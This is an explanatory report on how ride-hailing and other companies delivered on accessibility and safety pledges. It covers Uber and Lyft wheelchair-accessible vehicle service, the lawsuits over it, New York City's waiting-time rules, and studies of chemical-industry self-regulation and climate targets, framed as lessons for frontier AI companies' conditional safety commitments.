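# What happened to technology companies' accessibility and safety promises after deployment scaled, and what this implies for AI companies

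## What counts as a deployment promise and how delivery is measured

A deployment promise is a company's public statement about whom its product will serve, or how safe it will be, once it is in general use. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft have made such promises to wheelchair users and to the general public. So have developers of robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver), owners of large websites and, more recently, frontier AI companies (which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). Many of the older promises were made years ago, and for some of them there are data on whether the companies delivered.

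Uber's *An Improved Experience for Riders in Wheelchairs* (November 2018) reported average waits of 15 minutes or less for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) in New York, Boston, Philadelphia, Washington, Chicago and Toronto. A WAV has a ramp or lift and a securement device, so that a person can ride while seated in a wheelchair. Uber aimed for similar waits in San Francisco and Los Angeles over the next year. From 2019 through 2022, most of the waits tracked by California's regulator were between 20 and 25 minutes, according to *Ground Transportation for People with Mobility Disabilities 2025* (2025), a report by the National Council on Disability, the federal agency that advises the US government on disability policy. In Los Angeles County in 2022, a WAV took 15 minutes longer to arrive than an ordinary car. These figures do not separate Uber from Lyft, so Uber's own average may have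 been better or worse.

### Five kinds of statement

Companies make several kinds of statements about the future, and the kind determines what would count as breaking their word.

- An aspiration gives a direction without an amount. Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, called on firms for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the level to them, as described by King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.
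- A product announcement: Uber's 2018 news that MV Transportation, a contractor, would bring hundreds of WAVs onto the app.
- A numerical target with a date: Finnair's goal of roughly halving its carbon emissions by 2025, one of the examples in Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).
- A conditional promise has the form "if X, we will do Y". The chemical industry's trade association had a policy of expelling any member that persistently acted against Responsible Care.
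- A legal duty: Pennsylvania required Uber and Lyft to have at least 70 WAVs in Philadelphia between them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported.

Aspirations are nearly impossible to break. King and Lenox point out that a chemical firm could have satisfied the waste code by using less paper in its offices. A product announcement can be true when it is made and out of date three years later, without anyone having lied. Conditional promises depend on who decides whether the condition has been met. When King and Lenox wrote, the chemical association had never expelled a member for falling short, which may mean that none deserved it or that no one wanted to look. Conditional promises also make up most of the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, in which a company states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do at set thresholds.

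Real statements mix these kinds. Uber's page contains a claim about the present (15 minutes in six cities), a product announcement and a dated target hedged with the word "aiming". Legal duties also need a separate category because a company can present as voluntary what the law already requires. Philadelphia, one of the six cities, already had a state minimum when Uber made its announcement. A promise that no legal duty requires is a voluntary commitment, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own.

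### Measuring delivery

Delivery in transport is measured mainly by fleet share, coverage, completion rate and waiting time. Fleet share is the percentage of a company's vehicles that are accessible. It is easy to count but a poor guide to rides, since a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) parked in a garage counts as much as one on the road. Coverage is the share of places where riders can request the service, or the share of people who can request it. It is low for WAVs on ride-hailing apps. The National Council on Disability's *NCD letter to DOT OCR on WAV ground transportation* (2026) puts the number of US cities with such service at about ten. The completion rate is the share of requests that end in a completed ride. Waiting time runs from the request to the pick-up, and companies usually give it as an average.

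Parity is how service for disabled users compares with service for everyone else at the same place and time. Requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) may come from different neighbourhoods and hours than ordinary ones, so New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, an advocacy group, requested a WAV and an ordinary car for the same trip. As the National Council on Disability recounts, Uber's app found a WAV in 27 of 49 attempts and an ordinary car every time. The average estimated wait was 17 minutes for a WAV and 4 for an ordinary car, but the WAV average leaves out the 22 worst attempts, in which the app found no WAV.

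Suppose a company receives 100 requests a year for wheelchair-accessible vehicles in some city. Sixty are easy requests from downtown in the daytime, and a car arrives in 10 minutes. The other 40 are hard ones, from the outskirts or late at night, and a car takes 30 minutes. In the first year the company serves everyone. In the second it stops serving 30 of the hard requests and changes nothing else. By the third year those 30 riders have stopped asking.

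| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Easy requests served (10-minute wait) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hard requests served (30-minute wait) | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Completion rate | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Average wait for completed rides | 18 min | 13 min | 13 min |
| Share of completed rides with a wait under 15 min | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| Share of all requests served within 15 min | 60% | 60% | 86% |

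The average wait falls from 18 minutes in the first year to 13 in the second, although no rider got a faster car. A company that had promised an average of 15 minutes would have missed its target in the first year, when it served everyone, and met it in the second by leaving 30 people without a ride. The share of all requests served within 15 minutes stays at 60% in both years. But that measure counts a ride that arrives after 30 minutes the same as no ride at all, so the completion rate is needed too.

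The failure is harder to detect in year 3, when every measure looks good because the people the company failed have stopped making requests and are no longer counted. No statistic computed from requests alone can reveal this. Detecting it takes a comparison with earlier years or with the number of wheelchair users in the area, or test requests like the ones in New York, since testers keep asking after ordinary riders have stopped.

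Promises that name a number of vehicles fail in a different way. Philadelphia's minimum is 70 WAVs. If the whole fleet has 7,000 cars (again an invented figure), WAVs make up 1% of it. If the fleet triples to 21,000 and the number of WAVs stays at 70, their share drops to a third of 1%, but the companies still meet the minimum. If wheelchair users make no more requests than before, their waits need not change, but parity still gets worse because more cars on the road usually mean shorter waits for everyone else. If their requests grow along with the service, their waits get longer too.

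Uber would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer how many wheelchair-accessible vehicles it had in the Philadelphia region. It said instead that the volume of service had tripled and that the average wait in the city was a little over 12 minutes. Both claims may well have been true, but they are hard to interpret without a completion rate.

### What US law asks of private transport

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil-rights law, sets the minimum legal standard for wheelchair users' rides in the United States. Its section on private transport in the U.S. Code prohibits disability discrimination by firms whose main business is transporting people, and requires them to make reasonable modifications for disabled passengers. New vehicles these firms buy must generally be accessible, but the statute exempts automobiles. Under the Department of Transportation's rule, published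 by the Federal Transit Administration, a taxi firm may not turn away a disabled person who can use an ordinary cab, refuse to help stow a wheelchair, or charge extra for carrying it. If the firm buys a van, the van must be accessible unless the firm can show that its service for wheelchair users is already equivalent in response time, fares, area, hours and several other respects. These criteria are in effect a legal definition of equal service. But the rule's preamble, quoted in a letter from the National Council on Disability, says a firm that buys only cars "need never obtain an accessible vehicle". Uber and Lyft deny that the ADA covers them at all, and courts have not settled the question.

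### How often companies keep voluntary pledges

Much of what companies promised about access and safety therefore went beyond what the law required. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep such promises, because they are not a representative sample. Two large studies from outside the technology industry instead examined whole groups of companies, including both good and bad performers.

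King and Lenox published their study of Responsible Care in 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had started the programme in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands and ruined the industry's reputation. Member firms had to adopt its ten principles, six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures and staffing but no results. Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and no outside body had to check the grades.

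To find out whether any of this reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and industry. They scored each plant by the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions, and compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

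Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, by a statistically significant margin. The gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because too few firms joined or left in those years to give the method much data. The evidence is therefore solid that members improved no faster, but not that they improved more slowly. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to be members, which fits the suspicion that some used the programme as cover. King and Lenox mention a more innocent possibility, that members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously and so looked dirtier than they were.

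A company's progress report can be accurate without showing that a programme caused the progress. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme was probably not the reason. In one of the firm-level estimates, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, reported in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that its members had cut greenhouse gas intensity by 14% since 2017. Intensity is emissions per unit of output, so it can fall while total emissions rise. The figure also needs a comparison with non-members before it can count as evidence that the programme works.

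Later work mostly supports King and Lenox's findings. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found no environmental benefit from membership, using statistical methods designed to correct for firms choosing whether to join. By then the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside certification of the wider programme followed in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported in a preliminary draft that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' after certification, but also that the rate of decline did not change compared with those plants. These two findings are hard to reconcile. King himself came to think that outside checks matter,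 writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

Unlike Responsible Care, corporate climate targets include a number that a firm can miss. These targets are now common. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed one in 2025. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), published in *Nature Climate Change*, examines what happened when such targets fell due. It covers 1,041 firms that had targets for 2020 and had reported to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. The targets had to run for more than three years and cover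 most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

Of the 1,041 firms, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before it fell due and never disclosed the outcome. Similarly, Columbia News Service found that when 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year but included two new targets.

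The results depend heavily on how one counts the third of firms that went silent about their targets. Some of them had moved on to more ambitious goals. Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from disclosed emissions, 63% of the vanished targets would have been misses. If that share held for all 320 silent firms, which is a guess, about 72% of the whole sample met their targets and 28% did not. That estimate is generous, because the firms chose their own targets and reported their own results, and a firm can hit a target it would have hit anyway. The Responsible Care research measured whether a pledge changed anything, while this study measured whether firms did what they had said, which is an easier test to pass. Anyone who scores AI companies' pledges to governments has to choose between these two measures and decide how to count companies that don't report their results.

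The press covered a larger share of the successes (48 of 633) than of the failures (3 of 88), and all three firms whose failures were covered had admitted them in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the vanished targets. They also found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage, although announcing one had improved both ratings and tone.

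Mandatory disclosure did not obviously help either. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 57% of firms met their targets, against 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or that firms elsewhere were claiming lower-quality successes. Firms that got more press coverage on greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped them less. But coverage could hurt firms that admitted failure. FedEx and Kraft Heinz, two of the three firms whose failures made the news, saw their shares fall by about 4% and 6% relative to expectations in the days around the articles. Two companies are weak evidence, but managers who noticed would have had a reason to keep quiet about missed targets.

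## Wheelchair-accessible rides on Uber and Lyft across the United States

Uber introduced two services for disabled riders in 2015, according to the National Council on Disability. UberAssist sends an ordinary car with a driver trained to help disabled passengers, which suits people with folding wheelchairs. UberWAV sends a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), but only in certain cities. Lyft calls its own WAV service Access mode. Lyft's stated mission is to "improve people's lives with the world's best transportation", according to *Lowell v. Lyft, Inc* (2026), the Second Circuit's federal appeals ruling on a suit by disabled New Yorkers against the company.

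Lyft's mission is an aspiration and doesn't commit the company to a specific number of cities, vans or riders. Uber announced UberWAV as a product for the cities where it ran. Its 2018 claim about waiting times was more specific but covered only six cities. None of these statements promised WAVs nationwide, so neither company broke a promise by leaving out most of the country. But waiting times can be measured only in cities that have the service, so coverage is a better guide to how many people the services reached.

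### Coverage a decade on

Lyft divides the United States into more than 300 regions. It offers its standard ride in all of them, regardless of population density, waiting time or the number of cars. But it offers Access mode in nine cities: Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles, New York, Philadelphia, Phoenix, Portland and San Francisco. About 97% of its regions therefore have no wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) service.

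Uber had UberWAV in eleven cities in 2022, according to *Crawford v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2022), a trial ruling by the Northern District of California in another wheelchair lawsuit. Lyft's list included eight of these cities, all except Austin, Houston and Washington. The National Council on Disability's counts differ slightly. Its 2025 report gives "more than 10" cities for Uber alone but "about 10" for the two companies together, a figure it repeated in 2026. The lists in the two court rulings add up to twelve cities with at least one service, provided Uber has not changed its list since 2022. Counting cities also slightly understates the reach, since California, which helps to pay for WAVs, had some service in 22 counties by 2023.

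One of the public comments the council collected came from a wheelchair user in Nassau County, just outside New York City, whose accessible van had broken down. The local taxi firm had no WAV free that afternoon. The Uber app showed WAVs in New York City and Philadelphia but none in Nassau. A medical transport van took the rider about four miles home for $90.

Ride-hailing may also have made things worse for some wheelchair users. The council found that the accessible taxis they had relied on became scarcer as taxi drivers left to work for Uber and Lyft. Where no app-based service replaced those taxis, people who need a WAV have fewer options than they had before the apps existed.

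Where the companies offer WAVs, a government has usually required the service or helped fund it. The trial court in Lowell found that Lyft had launched the service only where it was required or subsidised to do so. Dallas is the closest to an exception, because Lyft has kept its service there after the requirement ended. California is harder to classify. In 2021, a federal judge in San Francisco described Lyft's service there and in Los Angeles as voluntary, but the state charges ride-hailing companies a fee on every trip and lets them deduct what they spend on accessible service, so Lyft was partly spending money it would otherwise have owed the state.

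Uber's record is similar. Some of its eleven cities required a WAV option, and others pushed Uber to offer one, for instance through fines. New Orleans did neither, though it had considered an ordinance requiring WAV service. Uber lobbied against the ordinance while keeping the city on its priority list for launches. The Northern District of California found that Uber took New Orleans off the list immediately after the city declined to adopt the ordinance.

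### Why drivers did not bring vans

Ordinary ride-hailing spread quickly because many people already owned a suitable car, but few own a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV). A dealer whose firm has sold WAVs since 1952 testified in Lowell that he knew of no US car maker that builds them. Specialist firms instead convert standard minivans, and had recently raised their price from between $16,000 and $18,000 to about $25,000, on top of the cost of the minivan. The trial court put the share of the population that relies on WAVs at 1% or less. No public database shows how many WAVs exist or where they are.

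In 2020, Lyft messaged more than 26,000 drivers in and around Philadelphia and Delaware to find people with wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs). It offered bonuses for signing up with a WAV or referring someone who had one. The campaign drew fewer than 130 responses and 30 referrals, and one driver went on to drive a WAV for Lyft. A single campaign in the first year of a pandemic is not a thorough search, but a better-timed one would have had to recruit many times more drivers to produce a usable fleet.

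Some of the companies' own rules also kept WAVs off their platforms. In New Orleans and in Jackson, Mississippi, Uber barred vehicles with aftermarket seating changes, which excluded most WAVs even from ordinary UberX rides. Uber told the court that it would have let a WAV owner drive if one had asked, but one of its employees testified that it allowed no exceptions. The plaintiffs in Lowell asked for a similar block on Lyft's platform to be removed outside its nine cities. It is unclear how much these rules mattered. The plaintiffs in Crawford had evidence of fewer than ten WAVs operating in each city, so lifting the ban would have helped only if the extra income had persuaded people to buy more, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it would.

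A WAV owner who does sign up has little reason to wait for wheelchair users. In New York City, only one Lyft ride in a thousand is a WAV ride. Lyft therefore lets WAV drivers also take passengers who don't need a WAV, which is called cross-dispatching. The drivers then spend most of their time where those passengers are concentrated, so a wheelchair user elsewhere may find no WAV available.

From 2019 to September 2021, Lyft paid a rental company to supply wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) to independent drivers in New York. According to the Second Circuit, those drivers spent only 2% of their time on wheelchair-accessible rides, and Lyft paid a fee even for vans that sat idle. Lyft concluded that the scheme did not work and ended it. Uber had a similar arrangement with Avis in Boston and Washington, and an Uber manager testified that the vans had not been popular with drivers.

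The 2% figure shows that Lyft got little for its money, but it is weaker evidence that the vans failed wheelchair users. Wheelchair users make such a small share of all requests that a van that also takes other passengers will spend little time on them, even if it answers every one of their requests promptly. Waiting times and completion rates would show how well the vans served them, but the ruling gives neither for the rental scheme.

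### The price of a reliable van

Both companies can get wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) reliably by paying a contractor by the hour for a van and driver that take only WAV requests. Uber has hired MV Transportation to do this in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Boston, and such contracts have provided hundreds of thousands of rides. Lyft has paid $40 to $65 an hour for each vehicle, whether or not anyone requests a ride.

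The cost per ride therefore depends mostly on how busy the vans are. For the Crawford trial, the contractor TowerWAV quoted Uber $52.21 an hour for service in New Orleans and Jackson. The plan was to run three vans for 16 hours a day on weekdays and 10 hours a day on weekends. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first two and the hourly price.

| Uber's estimates for the Crawford trial | New Orleans | Jackson |
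|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $800,000 | $550,000 |
| Cost per ride | about $400 | about $1,000 |
| Implied rides per year | about 2,000 | about 550 |
| Implied rides per day | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Paid van-hours per ride | about 8 | about 19 |

In New Orleans, Uber expected to pay for a full working day of van time for each ride. If the same vans carried one wheelchair user every two hours, the cost would fall to about $104 a ride. But three vans with no night service would not attract many regular riders, and if requests increased, the vans would start to miss some.

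The figures may be unreliable. Uber asked only one company for a quote, a few weeks before trial, and did not negotiate the price. Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that the quote might very well be inflated. He did not explain why the figure for Jackson was lower, although three vans at the same hourly price for the same hours should cost about $814,000 a year in either city. But the plaintiffs had no competing quote, and their expert did not persuade him that WAV service might cost Uber nothing extra.

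A larger suburban area would need more vans. Lyft showed at the Lowell trial that it might have to start with as many as 20 contracted drivers in Westchester County, just north of New York City. If each van ran the weekly hours that Uber priced for New Orleans, 20 vans at Lyft's usual rates would cost roughly $4 million to $7 million a year. Lyft, which had $5.8 billion in revenue in 2024, could afford that in one such county, but hundreds of its regions lack the service.

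Uber said in court papers that it had spent more than $150 million on wheelchair-accessible vehicles from 2018 to 2020 in the eleven cities where it offered them, Claims Journal reported. An internal presentation in 2017 had projected that the programme would cost $15.2 million a year, but Uber spent more than $50 million a year in both 2019 and 2020. It could probably have spent less if it had wanted only publicity. The overrun also gave Uber a reason not to expand the service to cities that didn't require it.

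### Whether the law covers an app company

Wheelchair users who wanted the service elsewhere turned to the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The companies first argued that the ADA's section on private transport did not apply to them because they are technology firms, not transport firms. They said they own no cars and only run a platform on which riders find independent drivers.

Trial judges have mostly rejected the argument that the ADA does not cover Uber. In an early ruling in Crawford, reported by Courthouse News, Judge Seeborg held that a company need not own or lease vehicles to count as a taxi service under the Act. The National Council on Disability quotes a judge in the same court who held Uber liable as a transport company because it sets fares without consulting drivers, chooses the cities and products, enforces standards of behaviour and sends staff to airports to help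 riders. In Washington in March 2021, Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a trial judge and now a Supreme Court justice, refused to accept that the ADA did not cover Uber's services. The appeals courts decided the wheelchair cases on other grounds, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open Uber's argument that the Act does not require it to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

Even if plaintiffs win that point, the ADA does not require a company that buys only ordinary cars to obtain accessible ones. The plaintiffs therefore relied on another part of the Act, which requires companies to make "reasonable modifications" to their policies, practices or procedures when disabled people need them to use the service. A company can still refuse a change that would fundamentally alter its business. Lyft argued that the plaintiffs in Lowell were asking the court to order it to provide wheelchair-accessible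 vehicles. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a judge disagreed in 2018 and let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had asked only for an end to violations of the Act.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Under the case law since then, a court may object if plaintiffs ask for a result without explaining how to reach it. But if they propose particular steps, they have to prove that those steps will make wheelchair-accessible vans available, which is difficult because the company holds most of the relevant information.

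In *Independent Living Resource Center v. Lyft*, wheelchair users in the San Francisco Bay Area sued Lyft over its wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) service. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Wins Lawsuit Alleging Lack of Wheelchair Accessibility* (2021), the service had longer waits and shorter hours than ordinary rides in San Francisco and did not exist in other parts of the area. The plaintiffs wanted Lyft to offer WAVs more widely and meet set waiting times. Judge William Alsup ruled for Lyft after a trial in 2021. He rejected Lyft's claim that the changes would fundamentally alter its business, since it already ran WAVs in other places, but he called the request a "performance standard" that left Lyft to find out by trial and error how to meet it. He also found the request too expensive, since the lowest estimate before him was $622 a ride.

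A law review article by Wuellner, Baek and colleagues (2023) treats the objection to performance standards as a new rule that limits what courts can order. The rule is a problem for anyone who wants to hold a company to results, because waiting times are much closer to what riders need than internal procedures are. But Alsup had a practical worry that a judge who orders a company to meet a target, without knowing whether it can, may end up running the service. The plaintiffs appealed, and the National Council on Disability's 2025 report gives no outcome.

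In Crawford, three wheelchair users asked Uber to offer UberWAV, its wheelchair-accessible service, in New Orleans and Jackson. Judge Seeborg accepted this as a proper request even though it left Uber to choose the method, just as a court can order a ramp without specifying the building materials. He also wrote that access to transport matters more than access to a museum or cinema, so Uber could be required to bear more than a trivial cost. When Uber complained that it had already done more than its fair share for wheelchair users elsewhere, he replied that the ADA does not limit a company's obligations to a fair share, and that complying with it is not a punishment.

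The plaintiffs still lost. On the evidence at trial, only an hourly contract was likely to work, and Seeborg found $800,000 and $550,000 a year too much for a limited service with long gaps in its hours. He added that his decision did not mean such lawsuits could never succeed. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in October 2023 in *Crawford v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. The National Council on Disability still listed the case as ongoing in January 2025.

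*Lowell v. Lyft* took the other route and asked for specific steps. Harriet Lowell, who uses a motorised scooter, and a disability organisation in Westchester sued in 2017. By the time the case reached the appeals court, they were asking Lyft to:

- show the Access mode option in the app and stop blocking WAVs in regions without the service;
- ask current and new drivers whether they had access to a WAV and wanted to drive it;
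- let WAV drivers take both ordinary and WAV requests;
- send WAVs first to the riders who need them;
- offer bonuses and incentives for guaranteed periods.

None of the proposed steps required Lyft to buy a van, which made them cheap but also made it hard to show that they would work. After a four-day trial in 2024, Judge Philip Halpern found that the plaintiffs had not proved that any of the steps would bring effective WAV service to Westchester. Their experts estimated that more than 500 WAV drivers were already driving into the county, but Halpern gave the estimate no weight because it lacked sufficient data. One expert noted that New York City's taxi regulator had learned how many WAVs there were by asking drivers, but the regulator, unlike Lyft, could withhold a driver's licence. The expert who designed the proposals testified that only the first two steps were essential and that the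 others were about efficiency.

On 27 August 2026 the Second Circuit upheld the ruling. It required plaintiffs to persuade the court that a proposed change would be effective, which in this case meant that it would give them access to rides in WAVs. They then need only suggest that the costs do not clearly exceed the benefits, after which the company must prove the change unreasonable. The plaintiffs argued that they should not have carried the heavier burden on effectiveness, but they had agreed before trial that they did, and the appeals court thought its earlier cases required it anyway. They had not challenged any of Halpern's findings of fact, so his finding that the proposals were ineffective left them little to argue. The court did not decide whether the changes would fundamentally alter Lyft's business.

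The Ninth Circuit is stricter: in Crawford, it required the plaintiffs to prove that the change was reasonable, including that it would not put an undue financial burden on Uber. A wheelchair user in California therefore has to prove that a plan would not cost the company too much, whereas in New York the company has to prove that it would, once the user shows that the plan would produce vans. The difference did not help Lowell, but it could decide a future case.

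The plaintiffs appealed only on behalf of residents of and visitors to Westchester, though News 12, a local broadcaster, reported the decision as a ruling that Lyft need not provide WAVs nationwide. At trial, the plaintiffs had also represented wheelchair users in all of Lyft's other regions without WAV service, and lost on their behalf. Their lawyer told the station that he remained confident wheelchair users in Westchester would eventually be able to use Lyft.

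### Lawsuits over unequal service

Two further cases concern places where Uber served wheelchair users, but allegedly less well than other riders. The Equal Rights Center's *Timeline of Events in ERC's Disability Discrimination Lawsuit Against Uber* describes four paired tests that the civil rights group ran in Washington in 2016. In each pair, a wheelchair user and another tester requested the same trip within five minutes of each other. At the time, Uber's app sent wheelchair users to the city's accessible taxis. The testers who used wheelchairs waited about 34 minutes longer on average and paid $6.81 more, partly because they were charged taxi fares. Four pairs are too few for a precise average, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

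The group sued in June 2017. By December Uber had introduced UberWAV in Washington, and the group amended its complaint to cover the new service. One tester then waited 36 minutes for a van in one attempt. In another, the app took more than two hours to find a driver, who took 16 more minutes to arrive. The group chose these examples for its complaint, so they do not show what a typical ride was like. Jackson's 2021 ruling let the case go ahead.

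In July 2024 the two sides agreed on an 18-month plan. Uber would pay drivers a bonus for each WAV trip and another for their first one, direct prospective WAV drivers to training in securing wheelchairs, and require proof of that training before they could take WAV requests. The published terms do not specify the size of the bonuses or set targets for vans, waiting times or completed rides, so Uber could meet them all without any wheelchair user getting a faster ride. Uber's own witness in Crawford had testified two years earlier that incentive programmes "haven't been very effective", although he thought they could work where there were already enough WAVs and customers, which may be true of Washington. The plan ran out in January 2026. The group's account of the case ends with the agreement, which it expected might lead to the suit's dismissal.

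The other case, a 2018 class action in the Bay Area, alleges that Uber riders waited up to twelve times as long for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle as for an ordinary car. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Independent Living Resource Center San Francisco v. Uber Technologies* lists the case as ongoing.

### Some service or an empty icon

Wheelchair Travel's *Lyft Access Trial Concludes, Verdict Weighs on Judge* reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers in Lowell responded to the shortage of vans by repeatedly telling the court that "some service is better than no service", even if it was unreliable or worse than what other riders got. Lyft takes much the same approach to its standard service, which it keeps open in every region however badly it performs there, without guaranteeing riders a waiting time or even a ride. If poor service is acceptable for other riders, it is not obvious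 why wheelchair users should have no service until Lyft can offer them a good one.

Lyft replied that displaying the WAV option in its app would not by itself create any service, and Halpern agreed. He also accepted that it would expose Lyft to reputational damage, and to lawsuits like this one, for advertising rides that never came. Brattle, the consultancy that did economic analysis for Lyft, summarized his decision as finding that nationwide WAV service was not economically feasible.

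The evidence favours Lyft in the dispute over the icon. One recruit from 26,000 messages, and fewer than ten known WAVs in each of the Crawford cities, suggest that most requests would have gone unanswered. The rider in Nassau County had an icon but could not get a ride home with it. The advocates still have a point, because Lyft does not know how many WAV owners live in Westchester or how many people there would request a WAV. It could have got some idea by switching on the option for a trial period and asking drivers about their vehicles. Clearly labelling the service as experimental might have reduced the risk of angry customers, though perhaps not of lawsuits.

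The dispute in these cases was over who should pay for vans hired by the hour. Nobody seriously disputed that the vans would carry wheelchair users. The plaintiffs in Crawford proposed a small fee on every Uber ride, and their expert thought ten cents would be enough in New Orleans. An Uber manager answered that the city's 5 million trips a year would then raise $500,000, which is $300,000 short of the quote. At that volume, 16 cents a ride would have covered the full $800,000. Seeborg objected that Uber would be charging the fee while its competitors did not, and the plaintiffs could not show how many customers Uber would lose. A city or state can remove that problem by charging every company the same fee.

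## Wheelchair-accessible rides where governments required or paid for them

Some cities and states set rules for wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) service on Uber and Lyft. They required a certain number of vans, a share of trips or a maximum wait, or they charged a fee to fund the service. Because the same two companies operate under all these rules, comparing their results across places gives some idea of which rules produce rides. New York City has the most demanding rule and the best data.

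### New York before the rule

*Left Behind* (2018), by New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, reports a paired test of how often Uber and Lyft found wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) and ordinary cars. In May 2018, the group's testers requested trips between Penn Station, the two main airports and hospitals in Brooklyn and the Bronx, at various times and on different days. Uber found a WAV in only 27 of 49 attempts, and when it did, the estimated wait was 13 minutes longer than for an ordinary car. Lyft found a WAV in 3 of 65 attempts. At the airports, neither app found one in any of 17 attempts, although both found an ordinary car every time.

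The group filed a brief on the city's side in a lawsuit over accessible service that same month, so it was not neutral. Its figures are also the apps' estimates rather than timed pick-ups. But the city's own records from a year later also show a large gap. In May 2019, Uber and Lyft took more than 15 minutes to reach about half the riders who requested a WAV, compared with fewer than 2% of other riders, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025).

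In their court papers, Uber, Lyft and Via, a smaller competitor, called service to disabled people "an important goal" and said their actions proved it. In June 2018, New York had about 100,000 for-hire vehicles, the city's category for cars that passengers book in advance or through an app. Fewer than 60 accessible ones carried any passengers that month.

### A quarter of all trips or a ten-minute wait

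In December 2017, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted a rule that for-hire companies must eventually send wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) on 25% of their trips, whether or not the passenger needed one. The commission reasoned that if WAVs carried a large share of the passengers who didn't need them, one would usually be nearby when a wheelchair user requested it. TransitCenter's *Riding the WAVs* reported that traditional car services joined the app companies in opposing the rule, which they said would have a "crushing impact".

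The companies sued in April 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tri-City v. New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission*, they argued that the share of trips was a poor measure of whether a wheelchair user could get a van, and that the city had picked 25% without any analysis. The National Council on Disability says the companies also expected that car makers could not meet the demand, and put the possible cost at more than $1 billion.

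The two sides settled in June 2018, and the new rules took effect in January 2019. The 25% quota survived, but a company could escape it by meeting targets for waiting times, either with its own vans or through another company that the commission had approved as a dispatcher. The commission's *Notice of Promulgations* (2018) set three steps:

- in June 2019, 60% of WAV requests served in under 15 minutes and 90% in under 30;
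- in June 2020, 80% in under 15 minutes and 90% in under 30;
- from June 2021, 80% in under 10 minutes and 90% in under 15.

A dispatcher that misses the target has 30 days to correct the problem. After that, the commission may withdraw its approval and put the dispatcher back under the quota. The companies preferred the target to the quota, which they had sued to stop.

The targets apply to requests, so a request that no driver answers counts as a failure, and a company can't improve its score by abandoning difficult trips. But the rule excludes requests that the passenger cancels within ten minutes, and a passenger who sees an estimated wait of 40 minutes may well cancel at once.

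The targets also don't account for people who never make a request. The commission's *FHV Compliance with Wheelchair Accessibility Requirements* (2019) criticized some apps for making riders go into a settings menu before they could order a WAV, and the companies for advertising the service too narrowly. In June 2019, Lyft met both of the month's targets with only 510 requests. It provided 24% of the large app companies' trips that month but only 6% of the WAV trips that approved dispatchers completed.

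The settlement also set no standard for parity between WAVs and ordinary cars. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New York City and TNCs Settle on Performance Measures for Accessible Service* (2018) objected that nobody could judge whether the service was equivalent without knowing how long other riders waited. The final rule required the companies to report request times for ordinary trips, but not when each car reached the pick-up point. The commission added that requirement in 2025 so that it could compare the two groups better.

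### How the fleet and the waits changed

The number of accessible for-hire vehicles in New York grew more than twentyfold in under six years. Published starting figures differ, mainly because they are for different months of 2019 and some are counts of licences instead of working vehicles.

| Date | Accessible for-hire vehicles | What the city counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 263 | Licensed vehicles |
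| January 2019 | 339 | Vehicles in circulation |
| June 2019 | 579 | Vehicles that made a trip that month |
| September 2019 | 991 | Licensed vehicles |
| June 2022 | 3,457 | Vehicles on the road |
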